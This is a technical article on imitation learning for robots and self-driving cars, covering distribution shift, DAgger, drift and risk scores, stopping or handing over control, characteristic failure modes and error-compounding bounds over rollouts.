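# Stopping a learned policy when it drifts from its demonstrations: risk thresholds and distribution shift in imitation learning

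## Imitation learning, rollouts and the edge of the demonstration data

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone or something that already has it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual motive, which is that people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program. One of the earliest successes in the survey is ALVINN, a driving project at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Its neural network, tiny by later standards, had a single hidden layer of five units and steered a vehicle across North America.

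A program trained this way has data only about the situations in the demonstrations. Small errors can carry it into other situations, where its training did little to determine its behavior. One safeguard is to compute a score at every step that reflects how far the program has strayed, or how likely it is to fail, and to intervene once the score crosses a set threshold.

### A car that learns to keep its lane

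Suppose a robot car learns lane keeping from recorded human driving. The car's state at each moment includes its position on the road, heading and speed. Its software usually works from an observation, a partial measurement of the state. In the driving experiment in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the observation was seven numbers: distance from the median, orientation, speed, the distances to the two edges of the lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each of two lanes. The action was a steering angle and a speed.

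A policy is a function that chooses an action from the current state or observation. The supervisor is the person, program or model that the policy imitates, and it can also supply the correct action for a given state. Here the supervisor is the human driver.

When the policy drives the car, each action leads to a new state, in which the policy chooses another action, until the drive finishes, fails or someone stops it. One such run is a rollout, and the maximum number of steps in it is the horizon, T. At five steering commands a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 300. Trouble starts because even a slight steering error changes the car's next view, whereas a photo classifier's mistake doesn't change the next picture it receives.

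### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to train the policy is behaviour cloning. The recorded drives become a list of pairs, each with a state and the action the driver took there. Ordinary regression, or classification if the actions come from a fixed set, then fits a function that predicts the action from the state. Training minimises a loss, such as the squared difference between the policy's steering angle and the driver's, averaged over the recorded states.

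*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains the problem with behaviour cloning. Let π be the policy and ℓ(s, π) its loss in state s. Behaviour cloning minimises the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states that the supervisor visits, but performance on the road depends on the average over the states that π itself visits. This second average is hard to minimise because changing π also changes which states it visits, and the only way to sample those states is to run π.

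Testing on held-out recordings does not help, since they come from the same human drives. A policy may match the driver's steering to within one degree on every held-out frame and still steer unpredictably with two wheels on the verge, if no frame shows the verge. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives nearly the same example, in which the human always drove near the centre of the road, so the data do not show how to return from the side. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy visits is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in much of the robotics literature.

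A small piece of algebra in Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, separates the two sources of error:

error on the policy's own states = error on the training states + (error on the policy's own states − error on the training states)

The first term on the right is the generalisation error, which more data and better regression reduce. The bracketed term is the additional error from distribution shift, and more demonstrations of the same kind may not reduce it. Ross and colleagues, for example, trained a steering policy on a human player's laps in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track floating in space, and counted how often the kart fell off per lap. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained almost no examples of recovering from a mistake.

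But that policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, so it may have failed partly because it was too simple to copy the player. Laskey tested this in 100 random grid worlds of 15 by 15 cells. With a linear policy, training on states the policy itself visited clearly beat behaviour cloning. With deep decision trees, which could represent the supervisor's behaviour, both methods reached the supervisor's performance at the same rate. A policy that copies the supervisor almost perfectly seldom reaches states outside the demonstrations. Laskey also calls the grid world an easy domain, where it is possible to collect enough data for a near-perfect copy.

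The gap remains on a harder task, even with a modern recurrent network. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The supervisor was a program with complete information about the scene. They held the number of labels (states paired with the supervisor's answer) at 26,373 and varied only where the states came from. Training on states the supervisor had reached gave 66.7% success in 511 simulated test scenes, and training on states the learned policy had reached gave 87.8%. Increasing the supervisor-state data more than fourfold, to 111,555 labels, raised success only to 78.8%, a little over half of the way to 87.8%.

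Engineers can also widen the data in advance. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), on the DAVE-2 steering system, warns that without practice at recovery "the car will slowly drift off the road". The training data therefore included images that showed the car off-centre or at an angle, some of them from cameras mounted to the left and right. Laskey instead added noise to the supervisor's controls during the demonstrations, so that the data would include the supervisor's corrections. When four people taught a robot to clear a path to a bottle on a cluttered shelf, the best noise setting raised success from 49% to 79%. Both methods cover the deviations that somebody chose to simulate. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates a single case of the textbook failure in a current system: a cloned policy starts near the road edge, steers back too little and leaves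 the road. The same model recovers after training by self-play, in which such positions come up often.

### The support and its estimate

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) defines the support as the set of states that the supervisor has a non-zero probability of visiting. For the car, this might be a band around the lane centre, at normal speeds and small angles to the road. The distribution can shift even if the policy never leaves this set, for example if the human driver touched the lane marking in 1% of frames and the policy touches it in half of them.

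Nobody can observe the true support. What a designer has is an estimate from a finite number of drives, and Lee and colleagues make theirs with a one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around a set of examples. Its decision function has the form

g(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

Each xᵢ is a recorded state, and the exponential is a similarity that equals 1 when x equals xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. A state counts as inside the estimated support when g is positive, outside when g is negative, and on the support boundary when g is zero.

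A large γ makes similarity fade so fast that the estimate can split into separate regions around single recorded states, while a small γ can produce one broad region that includes the ditch. Another setting lets the method discard a fraction of the examples as outliers, which makes it robust to odd recordings but can also remove valid states. Lee and colleagues describe states that occur in every demonstration, but only at the first step. As rollouts get longer, the share of such states in the data approaches zero, and the estimator discards them. In the car example, every drive begins with pulling away from the kerb, yet the estimate could mark this as outside the demonstration data. Lee and colleagues therefore use a separate estimator for each time step, which works well when the demonstrations line up in time but at worst needs T times as much data when they do not.

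A state outside the support can still be safe. Lee and colleagues assume that the supervisor never enters a forbidden state, so the true support lies wholly within the safe region. But the supervisor had no reason to visit many safe states, and these lie outside the support. The guarantee applies only to the true support, so an estimate of the support that is too large can include states that lead to a crash.

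### Drift scores and risk scores

A drift score is a number that rises as a state becomes less like the demonstrations. Two examples are the negative of g(x) and the distance to the nearest recorded state. A risk score estimates how likely the policy is to fail or err from a state, whether or not the state is familiar.

The drift score can be high when the risk is low, or low when the risk is high. If all the recordings date from winter and the car passes a field of sunflowers in July, the camera image resembles nothing in the data, so a drift score based on images jumps. Yet the lane markings are as clear as ever and the steering is fine. On a narrow bridge that the human driver crossed on every trip, with half a metre to spare on each side, the drift score is low, but a steering error that would go unnoticed on an open road puts the car into the parapet.

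Published work often uses "risk" for both. Laskey calls a state risky if there is little training data near it or if the policy predicts poorly there even on the training data, a definition that combines a drift condition with an error condition. Kelly and colleagues train several networks on the same data and use the spread of their outputs, which they call "doubt", as a risk metric. Doubt directly measures unfamiliarity. They treat it as risk because, they argue, a policy does badly where data are thin, and human drivers avoid dangerous places when they can, so thin data and danger tend to coincide. That argument is reasonable for the road edge but doesn't apply to the bridge.

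### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed to fix the mismatch by collecting labels in the states that the policy actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), usually runs as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations from the supervisor and train a first policy on them by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current policy and record the states that it visits.
3. Have the supervisor label every one of those states with the action that would have been correct there.
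4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In the simplest version, the policy steers the car throughout the rollout, and the supervisor's labels only shape later policies. A variant gives the supervisor control of a random share of the steps, and that share shrinks each round. In Super Tux Kart, after 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that no longer fell off the track. Behaviour cloning never produced such a policy, and its total error can grow more than proportionally with the length of the rollout.

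DAgger used about 1,000 labels a round, or some 15,000 for one track. It requires a label for every visited state, including the great majority where an improving policy already agrees with the supervisor. Early policies also visit states that later ones never reach, so the labels there are largely wasted. The number of rounds required by the theoretical guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. The benefit of additional rounds can fall quickly. In Boyalakuntla and colleagues' results, the first DAgger round added about 31,000 labels and raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, while the next two rounds together added about 54,000 labels and raised it by less than 4 points.

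If the supervisor is a program, producing those labels takes only computing time. A person has to produce them one by one, often from a video of the finished rollout, and may not do it well. Kelly and colleagues point out that people rely on feedback to steer, and that a driver whose commands are never executed gets none. Laskey found that human supervisors who labelled in this way could make the learned policy markedly worse. A rule that picks out the few states where the supervisor is needed could therefore save labour and improve the labels.

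### What a threshold can trigger

A score is useful only if reaching the threshold triggers a response. Five responses recur in this field, and papers often use the same words (intervention, query, safety) for different responses.

| Response | What happens to the rollout | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Request a label | The policy continues to act | Gives the correct action for that state, for later training |
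| Hand over control | The supervisor acts until control returns to the policy | Steers in real time |
| Halt or steer back | A stop command or a separate recovery policy replaces the learned one | Nothing |
| End a training episode | The rollout stops before its horizon and a new one can begin | Nothing to rescue the rollout |
| Raise an alarm | The policy continues until someone reacts | An operator, who may not be the supervisor, decides what to do |

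Requesting a label and handing over control are the easiest to confuse, because both call on the supervisor. Laskey's algorithm SHIV requests labels only in states it classes as risky. If the car requests a label at the road edge, it still drives off the road, and the label helps only after the next round of training. A handover can save the car immediately, but it needs a supervisor who is present and quick enough, and each switch adds to the supervisor's burden. *LazyDAgger* (2021) therefore counts switches separately from supervisor actions. In its simulated locomotion tasks, two handover methods, LazyDAgger and the older SafeDAgger, used about a tenth as many supervisor actions as DAgger. The supervisor in those tasks was another trained program, so the counts don't measure the burden that each switch would place on a human.

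Halting needs no supervisor, but it does need a system that can stop safely, unlike a car at motorway speed. Lee and colleagues restrict their method to robots that come to rest after every step, as many position-controlled arms do. Ending a training episode also stops the rollout, but its purpose is to control which experience goes into training, and in a simulator the next episode can start at once. An alarm alone does not change what the system does. In a recent robotics survey in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) likewise name monitoring, recovery and human takeover as distinct safety mechanisms.

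The right threshold also depends on the response. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, which are responses in rollouts that would have succeeded anyway, but raising it lengthens the detection delay, the number of steps between leaving the support and the response. A needless label request takes a few seconds of someone's time, so a designer can accept many of them, whereas a needless stop in moving traffic may cause a collision.

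## How a policy outside its data gets stuck

Whether stopping a policy is worthwhile depends on what it would have done otherwise. Many departures from the demonstrations are harmless because the policy steers back before anything goes wrong. Others end in a pathological state, a state outside the support in which the policy keeps acting without progress or from which it cannot return. Three mechanisms can turn a small departure into such a state, and a fourth can leave a policy just as stuck while it is still inside the support.

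### The training loss leaves the action open

Two policies that choose the same action in every recorded state have the same training loss, even if they steer differently in unrecorded states, such as when the car is on the roadside verge. Training could produce either policy, depending on the network's architecture, its random initial weights and the order of the examples.

The random seed used in training can have a large effect on how a policy behaves outside its data. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained two policies that differed only in the seed, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They tested both in dense traffic, with a town and weather absent from the data. One policy collided more and seemed more prone to hitting other vehicles. The other completed more drives, but it tended to stop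 when there was no danger and more often ran out of time. Over twelve training runs, the seed could change the success rate by up to 42% in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained to classify photographs cut the variation from 23% to 4% in an empty town, but only to 38% in dense traffic.

A more direct test is to put an object where the demonstrations never had it. Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy For Visuomotor Imitation Learning* with a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. In their simulated Push-T task, the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and in all 100 demonstrations the block started on the left half of the screen. The policy succeeded in 90% of rollouts from the left and 10% from the right. Most of the successes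 from the right came when the pusher happened to start on the far side of the block and knocked it back into the left half. When a real arm had to put a bottle on a plate, success fell from 60% in the demonstrated area to zero outside it.

A policy outside its data sometimes still moves in roughly the right direction. In a third task, the arm had to pick up a square part and drop it over a peg. When the part lay on the undemonstrated side of the table, the arm moved towards it in every rollout but never reached it. The policy had apparently learned a rough direction that carried over to new positions, but not the precision needed for a grasp. For the first second or two, such a rollout could look like a successful one.

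A skilled supervisor can widen the gap in the data. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) trained a navigation policy for a four-legged robot on 30 hours of remote-controlled driving. The operators followed clear paths and avoided moving obstacles from a distance, so the data lacked blocked paths and sudden close encounters. On a 300-metre route through an indoor plaza and a park, the robot got stuck in clutter and again in a corner, and headed for a railing unlike anything in its training. It finished only because a separate recovery routine took over each time.

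### Some steps are hard to undo

A car that is 20 centimetres off-centre can return to the centre with a little steering. A robot that drops a cup can't recover as easily, because the demonstrations show every step after the grasp with the cup in the gripper.

In *Rewind-IL* (2026), Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues measured how well a policy copes outside its data. They trained a two-armed robot on 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer or folding a towel. Without interference, the policies succeeded in 66.7% of rollouts on average. Success fell to 18.3% when an operator disrupted every rollout, for example by nudging an object or reopening a drawer, until part of the task had visibly failed, and then let the robot continue. A different method of generating the actions did little better, with success falling from 70% to 20% on three of the tasks.

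The operator deliberately kept disturbing the robot until something failed, so 18.3% is roughly the rate at which a policy could repair a failed step. Ordinary bumps would presumably do less harm. With a routine that moved the robot back to an earlier stage of the task, success under the same disturbance rose to 76.7%. The arms could physically have finished most of these rollouts, but the policy lacked a way to start the failed step again.

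Being stuck outside the data is different from physical irreversibility. If a cup has rolled off the table and smashed, neither a better policy nor a response one second late can help, but if it has tipped over within reach, a late response can still save the rollout. A simulated character struggling on the ground after a fall may also be recoverable, since getting up is possible but perhaps absent from the demonstrations. The acceptable detection delay therefore depends on which kind of failure the task tends to produce.

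### The plan holds together while the task stands still

Zheng and colleagues' policies predict a chunk of future actions at every step, and the controller averages the overlapping chunks to smooth the motion. Zheng and colleagues argue that once such a policy drifts outside its training data, it often keeps producing actions that agree with its own recent predictions but no longer advance the task. In their towel example, the gripper grabs the towel in the wrong place and the arm then hovers. Each command is plausible on its own, so a check for jerky or impossible movements would miss the failure.

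A little notation shows why a stall can last. Let f(o, a) be the observation that follows when the policy takes action a after observation o. Suppose the robot reaches an observation o for which

f(o, π(o)) = o

A policy can get stuck when its action leads back to the same observation, which produces the same action again. A deterministic policy without memory will repeat this loop until the rollout ends. Noise in the camera or the policy may break the loop, but won't necessarily move the policy in a useful direction. Demonstrations seldom contain such standstills in the middle of a task, because a supervisor who sees that nothing is happening tries something else. Training does nothing to prevent standstills in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

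*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, by Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), describes a robot that had 45 seconds to scoop rice from one bowl into another. In one trial, a policy trained on only 20 demonstrations moved the spoon outside the target bowl after about 25 seconds and stayed stuck until time ran out. The recordings left out every pause by the operator, so the policy can't have learned to wait from the demonstrations.

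To detect failures, Zheng and colleagues compare the policy's new chunk of actions with the plan from one step earlier. Their score, TIDE, is the mean squared difference between the two over the steps where they overlap:

TIDEₜ = mean of (previous plan − new chunk)²

Near the demonstrations, a change of size ε in the observation is assumed to change the policy's output by at most Lε, where L measures how steeply the policy reacts. The TIDE score then stays below roughly L²ε². Outside the data, L may grow sharply or the policy may switch to another plan, and either change makes the score jump.

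The score measures disagreement with the earlier plan, but a stalled policy keeps agreeing with that plan. The score can still catch the failure if the plan changes abruptly when the grasp fails and settles again once the arm hovers, though it then has only a short time to do so. In the detection test, it caught every failure on five of the six tasks, with few false alarms, and half the failures on the towel task. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak towel results to an under-trained policy whose predictions were inconsistent anyway. They also acknowledge that biases within a policy can suppress the signal, as one would expect from a policy that settles quickly into hovering.

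### The policy follows a misleading cue

A policy can also get stuck in familiar surroundings when training has tied its actions to the wrong part of the input. The best-known example is the stationary car that Codevilla and colleagues described in 2019. Their policies received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the demonstrations, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame, for instance because it is at a red light.

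Suppose the driver waits 30 seconds at a light, the recorder takes ten frames a second, and the car starts moving half a second after the driver first touches the throttle. The recording contains 300 stationary frames without throttle and 5 with it. The rule "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate" is right in 98% of these frames, but a policy that follows it will never start moving again after it stops at the light.

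Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. They counted it as the cause of a failed drive if the policy had not commanded any throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. More drives failed this way, as a share of the total, as training data increased. Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data, those trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. The invented traffic light example may explain why, since another hundred red lights would add 30,000 frames that support the rule and only 500 that contradict it.

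Training the network to also predict the car's speed was a partial remedy, because it encouraged the network to use visual evidence such as the traffic light and the free road ahead. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to start.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), published the same year, gives the general theory. It uses the example of a hypothetical driving policy whose camera view includes a brake light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver is braking, so the rule "brake when the light is on" fits them very well. The rule fails on the road because the light comes on only after the policy has braked.

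Such cues are common because an action leaves traces in the next observation, and in smooth driving the next action resembles the last one, so the trace predicts the next action without being a reason for it. Testing on held-out recordings again doesn't reveal the mistake. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V that compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with the history had a lower error on held-out data (0.834 compared with 0.989), but it drove 145 units of distance compared with 269 and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had about twice as many collisions, though that figure varied widely between runs.

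One remedy is to train a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by running the candidates or by asking the supervisor about states where the candidates disagree. This method needed far fewer questions than DAgger.

Later work narrowed the problem but did not eliminate it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that repeat the previous action, a form of the error it calls widely prevalent. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to find inputs that the policy should ignore, and tests the idea on two small control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer the policy's attention.

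*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) points out that the usual driving tests can hide the error. In recorded traffic, a car's next few seconds depend so heavily on its current motion that a policy may score well just by continuing that motion. The paper's benchmark keeps the same second of history but changes the destination, so the car may have to turn or change lanes where the original driver went straight. The paper reports that adding reinforcement learning, with rewards from simulated driving, improved on imitation alone.

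### Would large and varied data solve it?

Most of the robot-arm failures above come from policies trained on little data. Gao, Zheng and Ingelhag and their colleagues used between 20 and 200 demonstrations of a single task. One can object that these failures are mainly a symptom of small datasets, and that a policy trained on a large, varied dataset would act sensibly in states outside that dataset.

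Some evidence suggests that demonstrations with broad coverage can help a policy recover when it drifts. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small driving policy of 1.36 million parameters on 3.3 hours of deliberately varied demonstrations. His software listed the possible starting points on two maps and the manoeuvres available at the next junction, and kept a recording only after checking which manoeuvre the simulator's autopilot had performed. Each drive began up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off-centre. The resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside the training data. He also saw it recover from large deviations, with no correction method beyond behaviour cloning. An early version, trained on about seven minutes of manual driving, crashed in roughly one rollout in ten.

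The recoveries are impressive for such a small policy, but they are weak evidence about recovery. Kieto says he observed them and did not measure them in a controlled test. The car was alone on the road and received 25 points along the lane centre, computed from the simulator's exact knowledge of its position. A car that has strayed three metres still receives the lane's location, so its input may be much more familiar than a camera image alone would be.

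Variety in the data probably matters more than volume. Codevilla and colleagues' 100 hours of data all came from one town, and adding more after the first 10 hours mostly didn't help. In the Push-T task, by contrast, Gao and colleagues added data that a recovery program had generated from 100 starts on the side without demonstrations. Success rose from 10% to 80% on that side and from 90% to 97% on the original side. Broad data shrink the region in which a policy has to extrapolate, and recordings of repairs can teach it to redo a failed step.

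Misleading cues are harder to remove this way. Although Kieto balanced his recordings by manoeuvre, 89% of the short windows used for training showed straight driving and only 2% showed any braking. Because the loss is computed frame by frame, a dataset can be lopsided for training even when its drives are varied.

The objection is strongest for robot foundation models, which are large policies trained on many tasks and often on many kinds of robot. The success rates of single-task policies are not enough to establish how such a model behaves when an object moves or a grasp fails. A good average success rate in new scenes is not enough either, unless the test includes failures partway through a task.

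### What a drift score can detect

Extrapolation is the easiest case to detect. Wang and colleagues used a drift score that rises when the network's internal summary of an image is unlike those from training. It detected all 20 staged blocked paths and 9 of 10 sudden close obstacles. In the rice task, Ingelhag and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the average of the training data, relative to how much those data vary. The distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon got stuck, but stayed below 100 throughout the same trial with a better policy. The distance stays constant when the image does not change, so a stalled robot can remain above a threshold. A score that reacts only to sudden changes could stop flagging the problem during the stall.

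A high distance does not always mean that the policy is failing. The distance also peaked when the camera shook as the robot stopped, and two policies with similar distances moved different amounts of rice, 49 and 41 grams on average. Zheng and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance from the policy's earlier successful rollouts instead of from the demonstrations, and it raised false alarms in about 65% of successful rollouts and in every successful towel fold. Random network distillation, another measure of novelty, did better than their summary implies. They report an average accuracy of 0.59, but their six task scores average 0.81.

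Failed grasps are harder to detect reliably, because success and failure may differ by only one small object in a large image. On the hammer-and-drawers task, the Mahalanobis distance detected only a third of the failures. The distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, which Zheng and colleagues computed from the policy's own successful rollouts, detected 17%.

With the brake-light policy, a drift score would rise too late. A pedestrian ahead with the brake light dark is normal in the data, since every recorded stop begins that way. The scene becomes unfamiliar only when the car is much closer to the pedestrian than the human driver ever came.

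The stationary car may never trigger the risk threshold. The human driver also sat at a green light for a moment before moving off, so each frame lies inside the support of the demonstrations, and only the length of the wait is unusual. A score computed from single frames cannot detect that. A timer could, by counting seconds without throttle much as Codevilla and colleagues did, but it would also go off at every long red light unless it accounted for the light's colour.

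## How errors add up over a rollout, and what a stop changes

A policy that gets stuck at step 10 of a 100-step rollout wastes about 90 steps, and one that gets stuck at step 90 wastes about 10. A longer rollout gives the policy more chances to get stuck and more steps to waste each time, so the total loss can grow with the square of the horizon, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

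### The quadratic bound

Suppose a policy disagrees with the supervisor with probability ε at each step, measured on the states the supervisor visits, and each step of a rollout incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. Until its first disagreement, the policy takes the same actions as the supervisor, so it stays in states the supervisor would visit. After that, it may reach other states, and in the worst case it incurs a penalty of 1 at every remaining step.

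The probability of at least one disagreement in the first t steps is at most tε, since the chance that any of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. This is also the most that step t can add to the expected cost. Over the whole rollout,

extra cost ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

If ε is only an average and the errors cluster at the start, the sum can reach εT². Ross and colleagues write the general result as

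J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost of a rollout and π* is the supervisor. Doubling the horizon quadruples the bound. It stops being informative once ε reaches 1/T, because a rollout of T steps can't cost more than T. For the one-minute drive of 300 steps, a 1% error rate gives a bound of 900.

Some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own prediction. Its expected number of mistakes is

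T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if a slip had no effect on later predictions. The same formula applies if each slip reverses all later answers until another slip reverses them back, so the total is still about 29 even though the program sometimes recovers by accident.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a worst case in which neither behaviour cloning nor any other algorithm can keep error from growing with the square of the rollout length T. With S possible states and N demonstrations, the learner has a roughly S/N chance at each step of meeting a state in which it never saw the supervisor act. A wrong action there cannot be undone. The chance of having made one by step t is about St/N, and summing over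 the rollout gives a total of order ST²/N. Asking the supervisor for labels during training does not improve this worst case.

If the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, it can plan a way back to the demonstrated states, and the error grows as T^1.5 instead of T^2. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

### What labels on the policy's own states can change

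DAgger trains on states that the policy itself visits. If ε now stands for the error rate on those states, Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the supervisor acts for the rest of the rollout. The proof compares a series of rollouts in which the policy takes the first k steps and the supervisor takes the rest, with k going from 0 (all supervisor) to T (all policy). Raising k by one changes who chooses a single action, which adds at most u to the cost, and only if the policy and supervisor disagree. Together, the T changes add at most uTε.

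The size of u depends on how quickly the supervisor can recover from an error. If it can return within a few steps to roughly where it would have been, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. In the worst case u is of order T, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one. If a driver needs ten steps to bring the car back to the lane centre, at a cost of 1 each, then u = 10 and the bound for the 300-step drive is 30. If a cup has smashed on the floor, the supervisor can't recover, so u is the cost of all the remaining steps in the rollout.

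The two bounds also use different error rates. A policy might match the supervisor in 99% of the supervisor's states but only 80% of its own, which are likely to be more unusual. With u = 10 and ε = 0.2, the bound for the drive is 600, which is again useless. DAgger's guarantee therefore depends on whether some available policy can copy the supervisor well across all the collected states, including the unusual ones.

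### One error in a hundred steps

Consider a policy with a horizon of 100 that errs with probability 0.01 at each step inside the support. After an error it never returns, and every step outside costs 1, including the step on which it errs. The probability that it is outside at step s is 1 − 0.99^s, so the expected number of steps outside is

Σ (1 − 0.99^s) for s = 1 to 100 ≈ 37.2

About 63% of rollouts contain an error, and these lose 59 steps on average.

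If a monitor halts the policy after 5 steps outside, no rollout can spend more than 5 steps there, and the expected number falls from 37.2 to 3.1. But about 62% of rollouts now end before step 100, with the task unfinished. Every step after the error is either a step outside or a step not taken. If both count equally, the expected total is 3.1 steps outside plus 34.1 unfinished steps, which is the same 37.2 as without the monitor.

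A halt limits the damage a failing robot does and the time someone spends supervising it, but it does not make more tasks succeed. Its value depends on how much harm the policy does with each step outside the states covered by the demonstrations. An arm that keeps pushing against a jammed drawer may break something, whereas a simulated character lying on the ground uses only computing time.

A halt can cause failures if the policy can recover. Suppose the policy has a 20% chance of returning to the support after each step outside it. Without a monitor, it then spends only 4.6 steps outside per rollout on average. But 41% of its excursions last at least 5 steps, so the same monitor would end many rollouts that would have recovered.

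False alarms inside the support are just as harmful. In the original example, 37% of rollouts finish without an error. If a monitor also halts the policy by mistake on 1% of the steps inside the support, that share falls to 13%.

### Detection delay and the way back

To finish the task, the policy has to get back into the support. We assume that the supervisor takes over after d steps outside it, needs another d steps to return, and hands control back to a policy with the same error rate as before. The return time is a guess that suits a car drifting off its lane but not a dropped cup, which may take much longer to retrieve than it took to fall.

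The policy makes at most εT errors on average, here 1, and each uses up at most 2d steps, so the total is at most 2dεT steps on average. This bound has the same form as uTε, with 2d in place of u. Handing over control during the rollout therefore makes the total grow linearly with the horizon without any retraining, as long as d stays fixed. For d = 5, the bound is 10 steps and the exact figure is 8.8.

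| Detection delay d | Halt: steps outside | Halt: unfinished steps | Handover: steps outside | Handover: supervisor's steps | Handover: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 36.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 34.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 31.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 25.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 37.2 |

The handover leads to more steps outside the demonstrated states than the halt does, because the policy resumes afterward and can err again. For short delays, doubling the delay nearly doubles the number of these steps. With a delay of 50 steps, the handover does not reduce that number, because the return takes up the rest of the rollout.

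The table counts a supervisor's step as no worse than a step outside. This probably understates the burden of a handover when the supervisor is a person. With a delay of 5, the person steers for about 4 of the 100 steps but may have to stand ready for all of them.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The example assumes a fixed error rate of 1% per step, however long the demonstrations are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that under some conditions this is too pessimistic. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the supervisor's action. The penalty for long rollouts falls from quadratic to linear if three things hold:

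- The supervisor is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state.
- The set of policies that training can choose from includes the supervisor's own.
- One policy with the same parameters acts at every step, instead of a separate one for each step.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the supervisor's, and training discards every candidate that contradicts a demonstration. A candidate that would disagree with the supervisor at least once in 10% of demonstrations has a 0.9^100 chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of remaining after 100 demonstrations, so probably no candidate that bad is left. The remaining candidates each disagree at least once in fewer than 10% of rollouts, whether a rollout has 100 steps or 1,000. Even if every step after the first disagreement fails, the expected cost over T steps is below 0.1 × T.

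In the older argument, that 10% is an error rate for each step, and the errors accumulate. With one shared policy, the 10% already covers the whole rollout. If a separate policy is trained for each step, each can have its own gap in the data, and the quadratic growth returns. Randomness in the supervisor can also cause quadratic growth, although a condition similar to easy recovery makes the growth linear again.

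By this reasoning, training should rarely produce the policy in the worked example. It disagrees with the supervisor somewhere in 63% of demonstrations, so its chance of fitting ten of them perfectly is about 1 in 23,000. A steady 1% error rate therefore suggests that there were very few demonstrations, that the policy is too simple to copy the supervisor, or that the supervisor used information the policy can't see. Laskey's grid world results are consistent with this, because training on the policy's own states lost its advantage once the policy could represent the supervisor's behaviour.

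Foster and colleagues also prove that labels on the policy's own states cannot improve on this in general, even in tasks where recovery is easy. Such labels can beat behaviour cloning only if the policy class has some further feature that the learner can exploit. The result concerns worst cases, and they accept that the labels probably help in practice. They suggest that the assumptions in existing theory are too coarse to explain why.

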